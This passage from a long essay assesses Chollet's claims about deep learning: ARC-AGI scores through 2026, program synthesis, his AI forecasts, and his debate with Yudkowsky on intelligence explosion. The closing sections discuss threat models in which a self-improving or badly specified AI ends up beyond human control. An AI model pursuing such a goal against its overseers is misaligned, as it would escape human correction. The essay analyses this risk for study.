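His other objection, that o3 still failed at tasks people found easy, is stronger. In March 2025, the foundation introduced ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but takes people about five minutes a task. Chollet says base LLMs fell back to roughly zero and o3 to the "low double digits". His figure for o3 looks too high, given a forum post titled *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. ARC Prize reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest reached 24 percent at 20 cents a task.

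### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which followed in 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple turn-based games. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. As eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains, the scoring penalises wasted moves by squaring the ratio of human to machine actions. If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25 percent, and one that needs 100 gets 1 percent.

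Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with that harness. OpenAI objected that it threw away the model's reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

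In September 2026, the foundation tested Sol's successor, Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Many reports compared the 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent, which is still a very large increase.

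According to eWeek, Chollet had argued that when people build elaborate harnesses, the human intelligence is in the harness and the model merely carries it out. This is a good objection to a harness designed around particular games, but a weak one to OpenAI's adapter, which supplies memory and no hints about the rules. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the adapter is fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard harness is fairer for comparing companies.

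With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among players who finished each level. Because it excluded people who gave up, the baseline was better than average human performance.

Other companies soon caught up. The table gives the best scores in ARC Prize's *Results* up to 20 November 2026.

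| Version | Task | Early scores | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles that people mostly solve at once | Base LLMs: 0%, rising to about 10% by 2025 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | Base LLMs: about 0%; o3: about 3% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8%, standard harness | 100% |

GPT-6.2, released in November, scored the 100 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.1 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.7 percent. The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores probably come from runs with the adapter, since the 99.95 percent listed for GPT-6 matches Astra's result with the adapter.

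Smaller models did far worse on the games than on the puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The squared penalty exaggerates the gap, because a model that finished every level using six times as many actions as a human would score about 3 percent. Even so, the gap suggests that a high score on one version can reflect practice with its format, which is an example of the shortcut rule on Chollet's own test. He expected this, and according to a forum discussion among intenex and others, he wrote in February 2026 that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted ARC-AGI-3 "like they did for ARC-2". He gave it about a year.

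It took about seven months. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet responded to Astra by saying progress was twice as fast as he had expected, and that he brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but did not claim that Astra is AGI, noting that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In Chollet's terms, the games present unforeseen situations within one domain. Astra's score is therefore good evidence of broad generalization but much weaker evidence of extreme generalization.

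### Does test-time adaptation confirm the argument or rescue it?

The 2025 chapter seems inconsistent about o3. In "Scale isn't all you need", Chollet says there has been no progress on the problems he listed, including the inability to adapt to novelty. Later he credits o3 with signs of genuine fluid intelligence, by which he means the ability to deal with novelty. The two statements are consistent if the first is only about base LLMs. His claim that deep learning models cannot write new programs "on their own" while working on a problem fits that reading, but he also prints a simple puzzle and says that no state-of-the-art LLM can solve it, without restricting the claim to base models.

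On this reading, the history confirms his argument. He said bigger models would not be enough and that systems had to recombine what they knew while working on a problem. Scores on ARC-AGI rose steeply only when systems began doing this, and base LLMs still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

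Astra's notes look like further support. While playing, it wrote down each game's rules in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were and which actions had to come next. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world, though he added that nobody knows how robust the ability is.

A critic can read the same history as Chollet rescuing his claim by narrowing what counts as deep learning. Models like o3 are still trained by gradient descent, and when they reason, they run the same network repeatedly with its weights fixed. Test-time training is itself gradient descent. Chollet's moon rocket example in 2017 explicitly included networks trained by reinforcement learning. *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to* reports that in a 2024 interview he doubted LLM-based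 approaches would solve ARC-AGI. When an LLM trained to reason then did well on it, he treated the model as a departure from deep learning, though most readers of the 2017 edition would have called it deep learning.

The critic is right about the definition, but Chollet's claim that larger base LLMs would not learn to adapt has held up on his own test. His broader claim, that fitting curves to data cannot produce adaptation, has not held up, unless the adaptation comes essentially from the loop around the network.

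One of ARC Prize's results makes that defence harder to sustain. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It could still keep notes and see what its earlier actions had done, so it was adapting in some sense. But if that counts as test-time adaptation, the term covers almost anything an LLM does over several turns. Chollet's limit would then apply only to a model that has to answer at once.

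Chollet also predicted in 2025 that solving ARC-AGI-2 would require something beyond the test-time adaptation methods of the time. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 percent on it. GPT-5.6 looks like a stronger version of the same kind of reasoning model as o3, which counts against his prediction. But OpenAI has published little about how its models work, so it may have added something new that nobody outside the company knows about.

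## The book's forecast: program-like models, general AI and no takeover

Since 2017, Chollet has also forecast what AI will become once developers add what deep learning lacks. In the second Keras post, he called the forecast completely speculative and said he was sharing it because the ideas were interesting and people could act on them, even if some proved wrong. Most of the forecast remains in chapter 19 of the 2025 edition.

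### Models that work like programs

Chollet's forecast starts from recurrent networks, in which programmers write the loop by hand and training adjusts only the layers. He imagined networks with many more program-like parts, including branches ("if this, then that"), variables, lists, sorting operations and long-term storage on disk. Training would determine how a model combined them. The layers would provide intuition and pattern recognition, and the program-like parts would provide reasoning.

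A branch jumps from one action to another, so a model full of branches has no smooth slope for gradient descent to follow. Chollet therefore expected developers to train future models partly by other methods, such as evolutionary search, in which a computer makes random changes to many candidates and keeps the best. He also expected software to take over the design of models, which engineers in 2017 did largely by trial and error. Finally, he expected AI systems to build a global library of subroutines, or short, reusable pieces of program. A system that kept writing similar pieces for different tasks would work out a general version and store it in the library.

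### Finding a sorting program from two examples

To build such models, Chollet looks to program synthesis, the automatic search for a program that meets a specification. The specification is often just a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Suppose we want a program that puts three numbers in order, and we give the computer two examples:

```
3 1 2  →  1 2 3
2 3 1  →  1 2 3
```

Suppose also that programs can use only three instructions:

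- A: compare the first two numbers and swap them if the first is larger
- B: do the same with the last two numbers
- R: reverse the list

The computer tries every program, shortest first and in alphabetical order within each length. None of the three one-step programs or nine two-step programs fits both examples. AB sorts 3 1 2 correctly but turns 2 3 1 into 2 1 3. The sixteenth program, ABA, sorts both correctly, and it also sorts every other list of three numbers.

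That was partly luck. RAB fits both examples too, but it turns 1 2 3, which is already in order, into 2 1 3. A third example would have ruled it out. ABA also doesn't work for longer lists, which need a loop. Still, Chollet's general point in *Deep Learning with Python* is fair. He says a network needs a massive amount of data to learn to sort five numbers, still makes occasional mistakes, and has to be completely retrained to sort ten. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length.

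The number of possible programs limits program synthesis. Three instructions give 27 three-step programs but about 3.5 billion 20-step ones. With 50 instructions, there are about 10^34 20-step programs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 20 million times the age of the universe to test them all. Chollet says this combinatorial explosion is why program synthesis can so far produce only very short programs.

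He proposes using a network to guide the search, much as experience guides a human programmer. Developers would train the network on millions of successful searches to rank the possible next steps. If it could narrow 50 instructions to two at every step, only about a million 20-step programs would remain. The method would tolerate frequent errors by the network, because the computer would still run every candidate on the examples and discard the failures.

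The subroutine library would make programs shorter. Once the library contains a sorting routine, the search can use it as a single instruction, and a program that used to take 20 steps might take four. With 51 instructions, there are fewer than 7 million four-step programs to search.

### Two kinds of abstraction

Chollet's argument for combining networks with program search rests on two kinds of abstraction he introduced in the second edition. He calls the kind based on similarity "value-centric". Someone who has seen many beetles forms a prototype of each type, a sort of average, and compares new beetles with these prototypes. This is quick and approximate, and requires a lot of experience.

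"Program-centric" abstraction means finding structure that two things share exactly. For example, code that totals a list of prices starts at 0 and adds each item, while code that multiplies a list of probabilities starts at 1 and multiplies by each item. Both start with a value, go through the list, and combine each item with the result so far. Two cases are enough to reveal this template, which then works for any list. Chollet's library would contain templates like this one.

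Chollet says most thinking mixes the value-centric and program-centric kinds. For example, a mathematician has a vague idea of where a proof is going before writing down the exact steps. Chollet thinks deep learning is very good at the value-centric kind but has "basically no ability" to produce the program-centric kind.

That claim is too strong for 2026, when a coding assistant can turn the two functions above into one template on request. Chollet could answer that the assistant's training data included thousands of similar templates. That is true, but a professional programmer has seen thousands too. He also concedes that the two kinds are ends of a spectrum, so it is hard to say where an LLM's abilities would have to stop.

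### How the forecast has fared

Chollet gave no dates beyond "the medium term", so these scores can only be provisional.

| Forecast in 2017 | Position in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with loops, branches and memory inside them | LLMs mostly get these from the software around them and the code they write | Partly right |
| Such networks are easier to generate than source code | LLMs write source code on a huge scale | Wrong |
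| Training methods beyond backpropagation | Reinforcement learning matters a great deal, but still adjusts weights by gradient descent | Mostly wrong |
| Software designs the models | AI writes much of the code, but people designed the Transformer | Mostly wrong so far |
| A global library of subroutines, grown by AI | Models reuse pretrained networks and libraries written by people | Partly right |

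Chollet's forecast was most clearly wrong about source code. In the Keras post, he wrote that generating networks with program-like parts should be "far more tractable and useful" than generating source code directly. Generating source code turned out to be more tractable and useful, probably because programmers had already put vast amounts of code online for models to learn from, and nobody had a comparable collection of networks with program-like parts.

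His idea of guided search did much better. Coding agents, which test and revise the programs they write, work much as he described. In 2025 he expected research interest in guiding program search with learned heuristics to grow over the next 10 to 20 years, and by 2026 programmers were using something very similar every day. He doesn't seem to count LLM coding as program synthesis, though. In 2017 he thought program synthesis might be about to take off, but in 2025 he called it "very niche" and expected it to take a few decades.

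Chollet had forecast that new training methods and automatic design would replace the old approach. In 2025 he complains that models are still curves fitted by gradient descent and still use the Transformer after more than seven years. If he is right, neither change had happened. He deserves some credit for reinforcement learning, since he had listed certain forms of it among the alternatives. It lets developers reward a result that has no gradient, such as whether a program passes its tests.

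Chollet was right that models would reuse much more from earlier training. In 2017 developers mainly reused parts of image networks, and now almost every application starts from a large pretrained model. But the shared knowledge is stored in the weights, where nobody can take out one routine and check it. Chollet wants separate, reliable components that every AI system can use, so that each problem needs solving only once, but nothing on that scale exists yet.

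### Are hybrids necessary?

Chollet's favourite example of a hybrid is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, in which networks suggested promising moves and a search procedure written by programmers explored them. Waymo's self-driving cars are also hybrids. They use networks to interpret camera images, along with a 3D model of the surroundings built on engineers' assumptions.

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searched for proofs in Lean, and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, LLMs solved five of six with proofs written in ordinary language. The models did not need a checker to reason at that level, though checkers are still useful for catching mistakes.

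The case for hybrids is stronger when the budget is small. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, an ARC-AGI solver with no neural network. It uses evolutionary search, guided by hand-written pattern matchers, to find short programs that reproduce the example grids. It solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the hybrid scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard.

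The winning score in 2025 was 24 percent, so AlexNot seems to have added about seven points, though the two results may not come from exactly the same tasks. This supports Chollet's view that networks and program search have different strengths. However, LLMs had passed 95 percent on the same version by then, at a much higher price. Hybrids look like an efficient route to this kind of reasoning, but perhaps not the only one.

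### The critique Chollet left out

At the end of chapter 19 of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet writes that his perpetually learning, model-growing system "can be interpreted as an artificial general intelligence". He then tells readers not to expect a "singularitarian robot apocalypse", which he calls "pure fantasy" that comes from "a long series of profound misunderstandings of both intelligence and technology". He ends by saying that a critique of this idea doesn't belong in the book. The 2017 post ends in almost the same words.

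"Singularitarian" refers to the singularity hypothesis, which the philosopher David Thorstad describes as the idea that artificial agents will gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, improve faster and faster, and soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Chollet published the critique the book leaves out as an essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, in November 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, answered it passage by passage early the next month in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*.

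Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world is not a random sample of possible problems, because it has patterns. Take a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, an old rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads next at

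(*M* + 1) ÷ (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about 67 percent. The rule works for a coin of any bias, so it is more general than one that always gives 73 percent. A person is more general still, because they also notice when heads and tails alternate. Yudkowsky is right here, and Chollet relies on the same idea in his later work, where he ranks systems by how broadly they generalize.

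Chollet also argues that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He says that a human brain in an octopus's body might not last a few days, and that children raised in the wild never learn to speak. Yudkowsky answers that needing some experience doesn't imply needing a lot of it. The program AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days without any human games and became far better than any person. This is impressive, but the choice of Go favors his argument somewhat, because a computer can quickly play millions of games against itself but can't speed up a drug trial in the same way.

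Next, Chollet argues that if brainpower were the main limit, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world, but they don't. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains are nearly the same. He adds that the cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, but nobody could have inferred from this that humans would never reach the moon. I find this the most convincing of his replies.

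Chollet argues that civilization designs AI and no single mind could do it alone, so no single AI will design a better one alone. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players coordinating online, but one game is weak evidence. Chollet's forecast suggests a better reply, that AGI need not be a single mind. Developers can copy software, and in his plan every copy draws on the same library. A million copies that share everything they learn would be more like a civilization than a clever person.

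### Friction

Chollet's most serious argument in the essay is that whenever one part of a system improves, another part becomes a bottleneck. He developed the point in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *François Chollet*, where he said that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which lead to more discoveries. Yet progress has been roughly linear, he said, even though the number of scientists grows exponentially. He cited work by Michael Nielsen in which experts rated the importance of past discoveries and the ratings showed no upward trend.

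In his essay Chollet went further and claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy does. That refutes the claim as worded, but an economy growing by 3 percent a year takes more than 20 years to double, which is too slow to call an explosion. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that scientific progress has recently been linear and blames human bureaucracy, but he gives little evidence for that explanation.

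Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on whether it speeds up research faster than the research gets harder. Yudkowsky called this kind of question one of "returns on cognitive reinvestment" in the abstract of an earlier paper, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Suppose one advance takes 12 months and each advance makes the next twice as hard. If each also triples the amount of research AI can do in a given time, the next two take 8 months and then about 5, and progress keeps accelerating until it hits some other limit. If each increases that amount by only half, the next two take 16 months and then about 21, and progress slows down. Both cases involve recursive self-improvement and friction. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky had the numbers to tell which case we are in.

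The evidence available by late 2026 is mixed. Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, which is the kind of bottleneck Chollet described. But weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, named recursive self-improvement as a significant factor in its recent gains (Faridi, 2026, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*).

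OpenAI's figures suggest the opposite. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, a measure of how badly they predict text they haven't seen. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

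This doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argued that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. The measure is also narrow, because OpenAI used text from its own codebase. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such acceleration.

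The figures so far are compatible with both Chollet's friction and the early part of a runaway process. Outsiders can't easily tell which is happening, because the companies hold the best evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### Do deep learning's limits make AGI safe?

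In chapter 1 of *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet gives a different reason not to worry. He says AI won't suddenly become self-aware and take over, because "today's technology simply isn't headed in that direction". Expecting that, he says, is like expecting a better clock to lead to time travel.

Even if that is true of today's technology, it doesn't apply to the AGI in chapter 19. Chollet calls current AI a tool because it can't adapt to the unknown, and then forecasts a system that can. He says the shared library would make such AIs "constantly self-improving". If deep learning has the limits he describes, AGI may take longer to build and need components besides deep learning, but those limits wouldn't make it any safer.

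A system also would not need self-awareness to do great harm, because it could competently pursue a badly chosen goal without it. Chollet's own shortcut rule, that optimising one measure sacrifices whatever the measure leaves out, is a good reason to worry about this. In the podcast he said that engineers would spend more and more of their time on the objective function, the measure a system optimises, as software took over the rest of their work. He presented this as a change in the job, but if the system is an AGI, a mistake in the objective could be very hard to undo.

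The danger also doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Friction would give people more time to notice problems, but a system that improved slowly could still end up beyond their control.

Chollet was more cautious in conversation than in print. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his argument about friction was an intuition, not a proof, and that he only wanted to question the dominant story. When asked about existential threats, he agreed that some trends were concerning, including handing decisions to algorithms with very little supervision. He declined to make long-term predictions because he didn't think anyone could yet see what the dangers of AI would be in 50 or 100 years.
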